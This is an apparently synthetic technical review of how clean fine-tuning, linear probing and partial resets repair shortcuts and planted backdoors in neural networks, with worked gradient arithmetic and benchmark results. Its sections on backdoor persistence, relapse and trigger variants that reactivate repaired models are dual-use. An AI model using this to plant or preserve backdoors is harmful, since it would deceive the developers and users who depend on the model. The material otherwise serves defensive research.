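# Fine-tuning on clean data, linear probing and partial resets as repairs for learned shortcuts and backdoors: when they work and why the effect may not last

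## Shortcuts, backdoors and the repairs tried on them

A neural network trained on labelled examples learns whatever in them predicts the label, whether or not its makers intended it to. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, because of how the examples were put together, but not in general. A *backdoor* is a rule that someone has deliberately trained into the network, so that it produces a chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern or string, called the *trigger*.

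A model with a learned shortcut or a backdoor mostly works, but its weights encode an unwanted rule, and training a new model from scratch would be expensive. The cheapest repair to try is more training on data without the problem. Researchers have trained the whole network this way, trained only its last layer, and reset some of the weights to random values before training. The bad behaviour often stops, but it is much less clear whether the network has lost the unwanted rule or merely stopped acting on it.

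### Birds on the wrong background

The usual test case for shortcuts is Waterbirds, a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto pictures of sea, lake or forest, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training images correctly. The bird is the *core feature*, the one that predicts the label wherever the model is used.

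Whether the background counts as a shortcut depends on what the task is meant to be. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task as its designers intend it, and uses the term shortcut once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the designers had wanted to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the shortcut. The correlation can come from the world or from the sampling. Waterbirds really do live near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection.

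An ordinary held-out test set does not help detect shortcuts or backdoors. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all distinguished stars from moons equally well in the original images, so only a test where these features no longer vary together can show which rule the network uses.

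### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the classic demonstration of a backdoor. The researchers took a set of American traffic-sign photographs, added copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

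The attack works in practice because the gap between 89.3% and 90.0% is small. Someone who tests the model on untampered photographs finds nothing wrong, because the attacker plants the exploit during training and only the trigger activates it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) defines the whole class of attack by these two steps. The attacker also needs few doctored examples. The *poisoning rate* is their share of the training set, so 50 doctored images among 5,000 is a rate of 1%. Rates of about that size are common in experiments.

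### How much the two have in common

A network learns a trigger as it would any other feature that predicts a label. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to some other image then pushed the trained model towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that trigger. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

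Models of program code provide more cases between shortcuts and backdoors. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for strings that would flip the predictions of untampered models to a given label. They found such "natural backdoors" across 44 combinations of model, task and target label. The triggers are typically identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, that tend to appear with one label in the training data. They were weaker than planted triggers. Some might be ordinary adversarial inputs, since an optimiser found them, but Chen and colleagues argue that the search exposes cues the model had already learned from biased data.

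For anyone trying to repair a model, two differences between shortcuts and backdoors probably matter more than whether the flaw was accidental or intended. The first is how often the unwanted feature appears. Every photograph has a background, so the Waterbirds shortcut affects every prediction, whereas a trigger is absent from nearly all ordinary inputs, so the backdoor stays inactive. The second is whether the feature is known. A model's owner can often name the shortcut and find images in which it fails, but the victim of a backdoor usually does not know what the trigger looks like. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations and suggests that remedies for each might work on the other. That seems right for some remedies, but one that depends on knowing the unwanted feature will not work on a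 backdoor unless someone first finds the trigger.

### Which weights each repair changes

The repairs are easier to describe if we divide the network into two parts. The *feature extractor*, φ, is every layer but the last, and it turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x). The *head*, w, is the last linear layer, which multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds the results to give the score wᵀφ(x). With several classes, each class has its own weights and score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

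Changing the head can correct an error without changing φ. Suppose φ(x) has two entries, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land), and that a positive score means "waterbird". A head with weights 1 and 3 gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong. Weights of 1 and 0 give the correct answer, with a score of 1, but φ still computes the background exactly as before, and later training could raise the second weight again. This is *suppression*, in which the bad behaviour stops but can return because what the model learned remains. Removal would mean that φ no longer encoded the background, or no longer encoded it in a form that a head could readily use.

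*Vanilla fine-tuning* trains all the weights, φ and w, from their current values with the ordinary loss. *Linear probing* freezes φ and trains only w. Both come from work on adapting pretrained models to new tasks, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compare them in that setting in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Researchers who study shortcuts call linear probing last-layer retraining, and they usually reinitialize the head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued for it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, after finding that ordinary networks often resemble the toy example, in which φ contains the core feature but w puts too much weight on the shortcut.

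*Partial reinitialisation* sets some weights back to random values before fine-tuning. Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a general form. Write v for the list of all the weights, s for a list of the same length made of zeros and ones, and η for fresh random values. The reset is then

v ← (1 − s) ⊙ v + s ⊙ η,

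where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With v = (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), s = (0, 0, 1) and a fresh third value of 0.02, the result is (0.8, −0.3, 0.02). Methods differ in how they choose s. It may pick weights at random, the smallest weights, the last few layers or only the head. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wanted better accuracy from small datasets and were not trying to repair anything, but the operation is the same.

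*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes two variants that reset only the head to random weights. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the random head and trains only the feature extractor φ, which has to change its features to suit the new head.

| Repair | Feature extractor φ | Head w |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | trains from current weights | trains from current weights |
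| Linear probing (last-layer retraining) | stays frozen | trains, in work on shortcuts usually after a reset |
| Partial reinitialisation, FT-init | trains from current weights | resets, then trains |
| Partial reinitialisation, FE-tuning | trains from current weights | resets, then stays frozen |

Last-layer retraining with a fresh head also involves a reset, so the names overlap. But unlike the two variants in the bottom rows, it keeps φ fixed.

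"Linear probe" has another meaning, which is more common in research on how networks work inside. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a measuring tool. Researchers freeze the network, train a small linear classifier on the activations of some layer, and see whether it can predict a property of the input. The arithmetic is much the same as in the repair, but the network keeps using its old head, whereas in the repair the new head replaces it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a good score on such a probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the model depends on it.

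### Two things called clean data

All these repairs need clean data, but research on shortcuts and research on backdoors use the term differently. For shortcuts, useful clean data is *balanced data*, in which the shortcut appears but does not predict the label. For example, half the waterbirds are shown on water and half on land, and so are the landbirds. For backdoors, clean data is *trigger-free data*, which consists of correctly labelled examples without the trigger.

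Only balanced data contains counterexamples to the unwanted rule. On balanced bird pictures, the rule "water means waterbird" is wrong half the time and each mistake adds to the loss, so weakening the rule reduces the loss. The rule "yellow square means speed limit" never applies to trigger-free data, so a network with the backdoor can have exactly the same loss as one without it. If fine-tuning on such data weakens a backdoor, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

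Clean data and balanced data are therefore not interchangeable. The original Waterbirds training set is clean in the security sense, since its labels are correct and it contains no trigger, but the background rule still gives the right label for about 95% of its images. For a backdoor, the equivalent of balanced data would be images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, call fine-tuning on such images "exact purification" and use it as a yardstick. They concede that it is impractical because the defender must know the exact trigger. Some defences try to get around this by reconstructing a likely trigger from the model's behaviour and using it to make approximate counterexamples for training.

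### Measuring whether a repair worked

*Clean accuracy* is the share of untampered test inputs that the model gets right. A repair should leave it roughly unchanged, since damaging the network badly enough would also remove a backdoor.

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor's output appears. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, specify that the triggered inputs should come from every class except the attacker's target, because an image of the target class would count as a success even if the model had no backdoor. For example, if a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, the 100 in the target class are left out and the trigger is added to the other 900. If the model assigns 810 of those to the target class, the ASR is 90%. A model without a backdoor will not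 score exactly zero, because it misclassifies some images as the target class.

*Worst-group accuracy*, the measure for shortcuts, is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst when the test set is divided by both label and shortcut. Waterbirds has four such groups. After standard training, Sagawa and colleagues found an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average stays high because they weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so getting 40% of that group wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

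All three figures measure behaviour on one set of inputs at one time. The toy network with weights 1 and 0 would have perfect worst-group accuracy, and so would a network whose extractor did not encode the background at all.

### How a repair can disappoint

A repair may never have fully worked, which can be checked by measuring the same metric that revealed the problem and comparing it with a suitable baseline. Gu and colleagues give an early example, though the user in their scenario wants a model for Swedish traffic signs and does not know that it needs repair. They kept the convolutional layers of a poisoned network for American signs, reset the three layers above and trained those on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. An honestly trained network lost only 2.5 points to the same trigger, so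 most of the drop came from the backdoor. Neurons that had fired only for the trigger in the American network still did so in the Swedish one. Min and colleagues found more generally that vanilla fine-tuning and linear probing fail to repair poisoned classifiers when the poisoning rate is low.

A repair can also work at first, with the behaviour returning after more training. This is called *relapse*, and detecting it requires training the repaired model again and then repeating the ASR or worst-group accuracy measurement. Min and colleagues did this in their 2024 study with a few triggered examples in the training data, and repaired models with a very low ASR quickly regained the backdoor. Triggered examples could in principle teach the backdoor to any network, so the comparison with a network that had never been poisoned is essential. That network kept a low ASR under the same training,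 as did the models after exact purification. The quick return in the other models is therefore good evidence that their repairs had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it.

The remaining possibility is that the bad behaviour survived in contexts that the test left out. For backdoors, Min and colleagues showed that small alterations to triggered images can set off the old response in a repaired model without further changes to its weights. The evidence for shortcuts is harder to interpret. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests existing methods on data where the make-up of the minority group differs from the standard benchmark, for instance in the mix of species among the birds on the unusual background. Most of these methods lost worst-group accuracy on this version of Waterbirds, and last-layer retraining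 did much worse on a similarly altered set of coloured digits. The paper proposes a rival method, so its choice of shifts deserves some caution. A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar species also need not mean that the network has gone back to using the background, because those birds may simply be harder to recognise. Worst-group accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations.

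## Theory of what clean data can and cannot change

A classifier with two weights is enough to show why clean data weaken a shortcut so much more readily than a backdoor. Logistic regression, which is what linear probing amounts to when there are two classes, turns a score s into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For an example with label y (1 for one class, 0 for the other), the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weight on feature xⱼ is

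(σ(s) − y) · xⱼ,

which is the model's error times the value of the feature. Each training step subtracts this gradient from the weight, multiplied by a small step size η, the learning rate.

### A trigger weight without a gradient

Let the core feature be +1 for the attacker's target class and −1 for the other class, with a weight of 2. Let the trigger feature be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 6. Without the trigger, an input from the other class scores −2, so the model gives the target class a probability of 0.12 and answers correctly. Adding the trigger raises the score to −2 + 6 = 4 and the probability to 0.98.

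On trigger-free data, the trigger feature is zero in every example, so the gradient for its weight is also zero. Adding more clean examples or raising the learning rate doesn't change this. The backdoor can weaken only if the core weight outgrows the trigger weight or some other part of the training procedure shrinks the trigger weight.

The core weight has to rise above 6 to outweigh the backdoor. Each training step on clean examples raises it by an amount proportional to the model's error, which falls from 0.12 at a core weight of 2 to 0.007 at a weight of 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, reaching 6 takes about 40,000 steps. The core feature must also match the clean labels almost perfectly. If 1% of the labels disagree with it, the core weight settles at ln 99 ≈ 4.6 and the backdoor survives indefinitely.

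Weight decay is the usual way to shrink a weight without a gradient. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.01 and a decay setting λ of 0.0005, the factor is 0.999995, and the trigger weight halves after ln 2 / 0.000005 ≈ 139,000 steps. With both effects, the two weights meet sooner, after about 26,000 steps. But a defender who trains 100 times on 5,000 clean images in batches of 128 takes only about 4,000 steps. By then the core weight is about 3.8 and the trigger weight 5.9, and the triggered input still gets the target label with a probability of 0.89.

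### A shortcut on balanced data

The toy bird classifier from earlier, with a core weight of 1 and a shortcut weight of 3, behaves very differently on balanced data. A waterbird on water scores 4, so the error and the gradient on the shortcut weight are both only −0.018. A waterbird on land scores −2, which gives an error of −0.881. Its background feature is −1, so the gradient is +0.881. Landbirds give the same two gradients by symmetry.

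Matching and conflicting images are equally common, so the average gradient is (0.881 − 0.018)/2 = 0.431, and one step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the shortcut weight from 3 to about 2.996. The core weight rises by a similar amount, because the bird agrees with the label in every image. The gradient from a conflicting image is 49 times as large as that from a matching one, because the model gets the conflicting image wrong. Training keeps lowering the shortcut weight until it reaches zero.

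On data with the original Waterbirds proportions, where 95% of the backgrounds match, the average gradient at the start is 0.027, a sixteenth as large. The shortcut weight also stops falling at about 1.5, where the many small errors on matching images balance the few large errors on mismatched ones.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found the same dependence on balance in real networks. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training set and for the held-out set used to retrain the head. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis, which was that features of the training images collapse onto their class averages and that a new head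 fitted to unseen images avoids the resulting bias.

### Clean data that vary along the trigger

The zero-gradient argument holds only if the trigger feature is exactly 0 on every clean input. That is a strong assumption for images, because the pixels a yellow square would cover vary widely in ordinary photographs. Suppose the trigger feature takes small random values on clean inputs, unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight of 6 then adds noise to the clean scores, which raises the loss, so training shrinks the weight. In the example above, this initially shrinks the weight about twice as fast as weight decay does. The effect fades as the model becomes more confident on clean data.

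Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, prove a version of this for a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic part, fit by least squares to two Gaussian clouds of inputs. The clean data vary in every direction, though possibly very little in some. With no poisoned examples, the best fit is an ordinary linear classifier, and a trigger unrelated to the class signal has no effect on it, so the attack success rate equals the model's normal error rate. In this setting, enough training on enough clean data would remove the backdoor.

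The theorem describes only the end point of training, which could take a very long time to reach. Under least squares, gradient descent corrects the weight along a given direction at a speed proportional to how much the data vary in that direction. In Seddik and Seddik's formula for the linear case, the attacker can use the weakest trigger when it lies along the direction in which clean data vary least, which is also the direction that clean training corrects most slowly.

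### The gradient inner product in deep networks

In a deep network the trigger does not have a weight to itself. The filters that detect it also process ordinary images, so clean training alters them and can strengthen or weaken the backdoor as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a first-order estimate of this side effect. Write G_cl for the gradient of the clean loss and G_bd for the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen output. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. One clean step changes the weights by −η G_cl, so

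change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl).

If the inner product is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and erodes the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training reinforces the backdoor. If it is near zero, clean training hardly affects the backdoor, so the backdoor survives. The size of the product determines how fast the backdoor changes, and the starting loss determines how far the backdoor has to erode before the model's answers change.

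In the two-weight example, G_cl is (−0.119, 0) and G_bd is (0.018, −0.018), with the core weight listed first. Their inner product is −0.0021, so one step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by only about 0.00002 from its starting value of 0.018. The triggered input changes class only when that loss reaches 0.69. The entire increase comes from the change in the core weight, as the earlier argument implies.

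The sign is partly predictable. If the attacker trained the network to convergence on data with poisoning rate π, then (1 − π) G_cl + π G_bd = 0, so the clean and backdoor gradients point in opposite directions unless both are zero. Clean fine-tuning should therefore weaken a backdoor from ordinary poisoning at first, provided the defender's clean data resemble the attacker's. Zhan and colleagues measured negative values in their three original backdoored coding models, although those backdoors partly survived fine-tuning.

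One reason a backdoor can survive is that both gradients may be close to zero. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, assume that the planted weights are a minimum of the backdoor loss, so the first-order term of its Taylor expansion vanishes. This leaves ½ dᵀHd, where d is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. This term grows with the square of the distance moved, so a network that stays close to its old weights keeps its backdoor. Fine-tuning tends not to move a model far if it already does well on clean data.

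Wei and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. They fine-tuned each classifier on all the clean data they had, then measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones and for the same distance beyond. The backdoor loss stayed low up to the fine-tuned weights for every attack except BadNets. Beyond that point it rose substantially, with little increase in the clean loss. Weights with good clean accuracy and a much weaker backdoor therefore lay further in the same direction, but moving there would have done little to lower the clean loss.

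The evidence from language models only partly fits the estimate. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared only two triggers, both on a sentiment-classification task. For one, the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20, and the ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. For the other, the similarity was 0.60, and the ASR stayed at 100%. The backdoor with the higher similarity persisted better, as the estimate predicts, but 0.20 is positive, so the first backdoor should have become stronger. Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the final layer's activations rather than the weights, so their similarity is only a proxy for the inner product above. Their bound on the backdoor loss also includes a term that grows with the square of the weight change, and this term can outweigh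 a small positive similarity.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask what training would remove a backdoor completely, meaning that the network gives the same outputs as one that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. They use the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. Under this approximation, the repair must oppose the weight change that planted the backdoor, along the same direction, while staying at right angles to what the network learned from clean data.

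Trigger-free data cannot do this if the clean and backdoor tasks have orthogonal gradients, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the gradients to be roughly orthogonal. Suitable training examples would be ones that the backdoored model assigns to the target class and a clean model labels correctly, which essentially means triggered images with their true labels. Some attacks produce a backdoor task that overlaps with the clean one. Clean training can then affect the backdoor, but removing the backdoor without damaging ordinary accuracy also becomes harder.

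### Probing first and fine-tuning second

Kumar and colleagues' argument for linear probing before fine-tuning the whole network also relies on a zero gradient, but one layer down. They study a linear network f(x) = vᵀBx, where B is the feature extractor and v the head, on training data that do not span the input space. In directions orthogonal to every training input, the gradient for B is zero and the features stay the same, while in other directions they change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *feature distortion*.

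For example, suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained extractor computes x₁ + x₂, and every training example has x₂ = 0. Linear probing finds a head of 2, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 changes both the head and the extractor, ending with a head of about 1.25 and an extractor that computes about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The coefficient on x₁ is correct, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but the coefficient on x₂ is 1.25 instead of 2. If fine-tuning starts from the probed head, the training loss is already zero, so neither the head nor the extractor changes.

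Kumar and colleagues prove that when the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts with random or zero weights, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on inputs outside the training directions. This holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help. The proof relies on strict assumptions: a linear extractor, squared loss, very small steps, nearly ideal features and test inputs that go well beyond the training data. They also prove that probing first and then fine-tuning avoids the problem, but only for perfect features, and they acknowledge that probing alone would be enough in that case.

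Their experiments with deep networks support the ranking better than the mechanism. Average accuracy over ten shifted test sets was 59.3% for fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for the two-step procedure. When the test images closely resembled the training images, as in the CIFAR-10.1 set, fine-tuning was more accurate than probing, at 92.3% compared with 82.7%. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This gap is rather small, given that in the theory features outside the training directions do not move at all. The two-step procedure moved both by about 0.001, as expected.

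Ren, Guo and colleagues later qualified the advice in *How to Prepare your Task-head for Finetuning*, pointing out that a fully trained head leaves the extractor with no gradient, which is a drawback whenever the features need to adapt to the new task. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to transformers. It attributes the reduced distortion partly to the accurate predictions after probing, as Kumar and colleagues did, and partly to the larger head weights that probing produces.

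Training a linear probe before fine-tuning makes sense for shortcuts if the extractor already contains the core feature, but it is probably the wrong order for backdoors. The theory assumes that the pretrained features should be preserved, whereas the extractor of a backdoored network may contain a trigger detector. If the head already fits the clean data, fine-tuning produces almost no gradient to change that detector.

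### When the extractor learns the core feature

Last-layer retraining depends on an extractor that has learned the core feature well, and Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, work out when it does. In their model the label equals the core feature plus some noise. During training the shortcut feature equals the label plus some noise of its own, and in the test environment only that noise remains. Write a for the standard deviation of the noise in the core relation and b for that in the shortcut. The solution with the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of

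α = b² / (a² + b²)

and the shortcut the rest. With a = 1 and b = 2 the core feature gets 0.8. If the two noise levels change places, it gets 0.2. The network therefore learns both features, and relies more on the one that predicts the training labels more precisely.

Retraining the head cannot always undo this. In the bird example, each feature had its own entry in φ(x), so a head could ignore the background. Ye and colleagues assume an extractor with far fewer outputs than inputs, which can blend the two features. If the core feature has a small share of the blend, the new head has to scale up the whole blend, which also amplifies the shortcut's noise. When the core relation is less noisy than the shortcut, the error after retraining is at most 1 + a²/b² times the best possible, or 1.25 times in the first example. When the core relation is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error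 that can be as high as 1 + a²/(2b²) times the best possible, or three times in the second example.

Waterbirds is a favourable case because its labels match the bird almost perfectly and the background only 95% of the time. Ye and colleagues made it harder by flipping up to 10% of the labels while keeping the background equally predictive. They then retrained the last layer on two feature extractors, one with only general pretraining and one also trained on Waterbirds. With no flipped labels, the extra training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. With 10% flipped, it reduced worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points, because the network had lost useful features from pretraining.

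Their remedy, *Freeze then Train*, protects some of those features by freezing them while the rest train as usual. It selects the features to freeze from the pretrained network by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels. In the linear model, last-layer retraining then approaches the best possible error at almost any noise level, provided the frozen set is large enough. On Waterbirds with 10% flipped labels, worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training. However, the features must be frozen before the network learns the shortcut, so the method is of little use to someone who receives only the finished model.

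### What the models leave out

The first-order estimate covers a single step. Zhan and colleagues warn that gradients can change direction during training, so the initial inner product does not determine the whole course of fine-tuning. The kernel approximation is similarly limited because it holds each input's gradient fixed, which rules out large changes in what the network's layers compute.

A more serious omission is how a deep extractor represents a trigger. The two-weight model gives the trigger its own feature, which leads to two firm predictions that are not reliable for real networks. The first is that, without weight decay, linear probing on trigger-free data never changes the trigger weight, so it can weaken the backdoor only by increasing the core weight. The second is that if the defender resets the head first, the trigger weight restarts near zero and stays there, so the backdoor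 always disappears from the model's behaviour.

Linear probing removes some backdoors, mainly at high poisoning rates, and *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes a defence that trains only the last layer on clean data. Probing probably works in these cases because the trigger shifts φ(x) along directions in which clean images also vary, so clean data provide a gradient for the relevant head weights, much as in Seddik and Seddik's model.

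A reset head can fail for the opposite reason, which is that the extractor already gives triggered images the same features as the target class. Suppose φ(x) has a single entry, which is +1 for images of the target class and for any image with the trigger, and −1 for all others. Every head that classifies the clean images correctly will then assign the triggered ones to the target class, however often the defender resets and retrains it. The Swedish traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, in which the trigger still did damage after they had replaced the upper layers, may be a partial case of this. Most real extractors probably lie between the two extremes, and none of these models can predict where a particular deep network will fall.

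## Benchmarks with natural shortcuts

Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether biased networks learn the core feature by removing the shortcut from the test images. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

The network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on images with grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any mismatched birds, reached 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey-background ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The biased networks could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as a network that had never seen a misleading background.

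All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the researchers also trained smaller ones without pretraining. Each image stacked an easy picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, on top of a harder one, and the label depended on the harder one. When the easy picture matched the label in every training image, the network relied on it alone, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier fitted to the network's features on balanced data could still classify the harder picture well if it was another digit or an item of clothing. If it was a photograph of a car or truck, the new classifier worked well only when the easy picture did not match the label in at least 1% of the network's training images.

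### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this observation into a repair called *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), which retrains the model's last layer on balanced data.

1. Train the whole network on the biased data with the ordinary loss.
2. Freeze the extractor φ and throw away the head.
3. Take held-out images with known labels and backgrounds. Keep all of the smallest group and draw an equally large random sample from each of the others.
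4. Compute φ(x) for these images and fit a new head to the results by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random samples and average the resulting heads. They tune only the strength of the penalty, using half of the held-out data, and then refit on all of it.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is the person's sex, since blond men make up only about 1% of the data. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, which is expected because using the shortcut raises the weighted average.

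The main competitor was Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had introduced along with Waterbirds. It trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training image. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, so DFR matched it using group labels only for a small held-out set.

Refitting the head helped less with a bias that ran through all of ImageNet. Image classifiers tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard network classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting its head on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. A new head can only use the features the extractor computes, and here those seem to have been mostly about texture.

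### How much pretraining decides

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure how well the feature extractors of many networks encode the core feature. They refitted each network's head on balanced data and used the resulting worst-group accuracy as the measure.

By this measure, Group DRO had hardly improved the features. On Waterbirds it scored 90.6% against 68.8% for ordinary training, but after DFR ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% against 90.0%. Across the datasets, none of the specialised training methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a new head, so most of their advantage had come from better weights in the last layer.

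The choice of pretrained network made a much larger difference. A standard ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new head. Training its extractor on Waterbirds first added less than five points. That extra training made almost no difference (94.0% before and 94.3% after) for ConvNext, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species. The best ConvNext reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main benchmark for feature learning.

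I would expect that caution to apply to repairs as well.

A network pretrained on ImageNet learns a lot about birds and faces, but much less about satellite images or X-rays. On satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, where the shortcut was the region of the world, the highest worst-group accuracy after DFR was 50.6%. On chest X-rays, DFR often failed to improve the network. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that those networks already weighted their features correctly.

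They also refitted heads to predict the background instead of the bird. On a network trained normally on Waterbirds, such a head had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, about the same as for predicting the bird. DFR leaves the background information in the network, so it only suppresses the shortcut.

### Neural collapse, margins and group balance

The gradient argument explains why the balanced data used in DFR should help. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that worst-group accuracy could also improve substantially when the held-out data was a part of the biased training set that the network had not seen. They left the reason open, and in 2025 Hill and colleagues set out to explain it, starting with a two-part hypothesis.

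The first part was *neural collapse*, in which training features converge to their class averages. The majority group dominates those averages, so a head that separates them may misclassify minority examples. The second part concerned the new head. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent slowly approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, this classifier also has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

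Hill and colleagues tested both parts on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of a demographic group. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are the shortcut for "contradicts".

They measured collapse with

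NC₁ = tr(Σ_A Σ_R†) / C,

where Σ_A is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_R the covariance of the class averages, † the pseudo-inverse and C the number of classes. Full collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. It fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level on all four datasets, even when training ran for more than three times the usual length. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. There was little sign of a collapse that fresh data could undo.

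The evidence did not support the margin explanation either. If it were right, groups with a larger minimum margin in the held-out data should have higher test accuracy. The correlation was below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds, close to zero in CivilComments, and never above 0.53 in any dataset. The new heads had also not converged to the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

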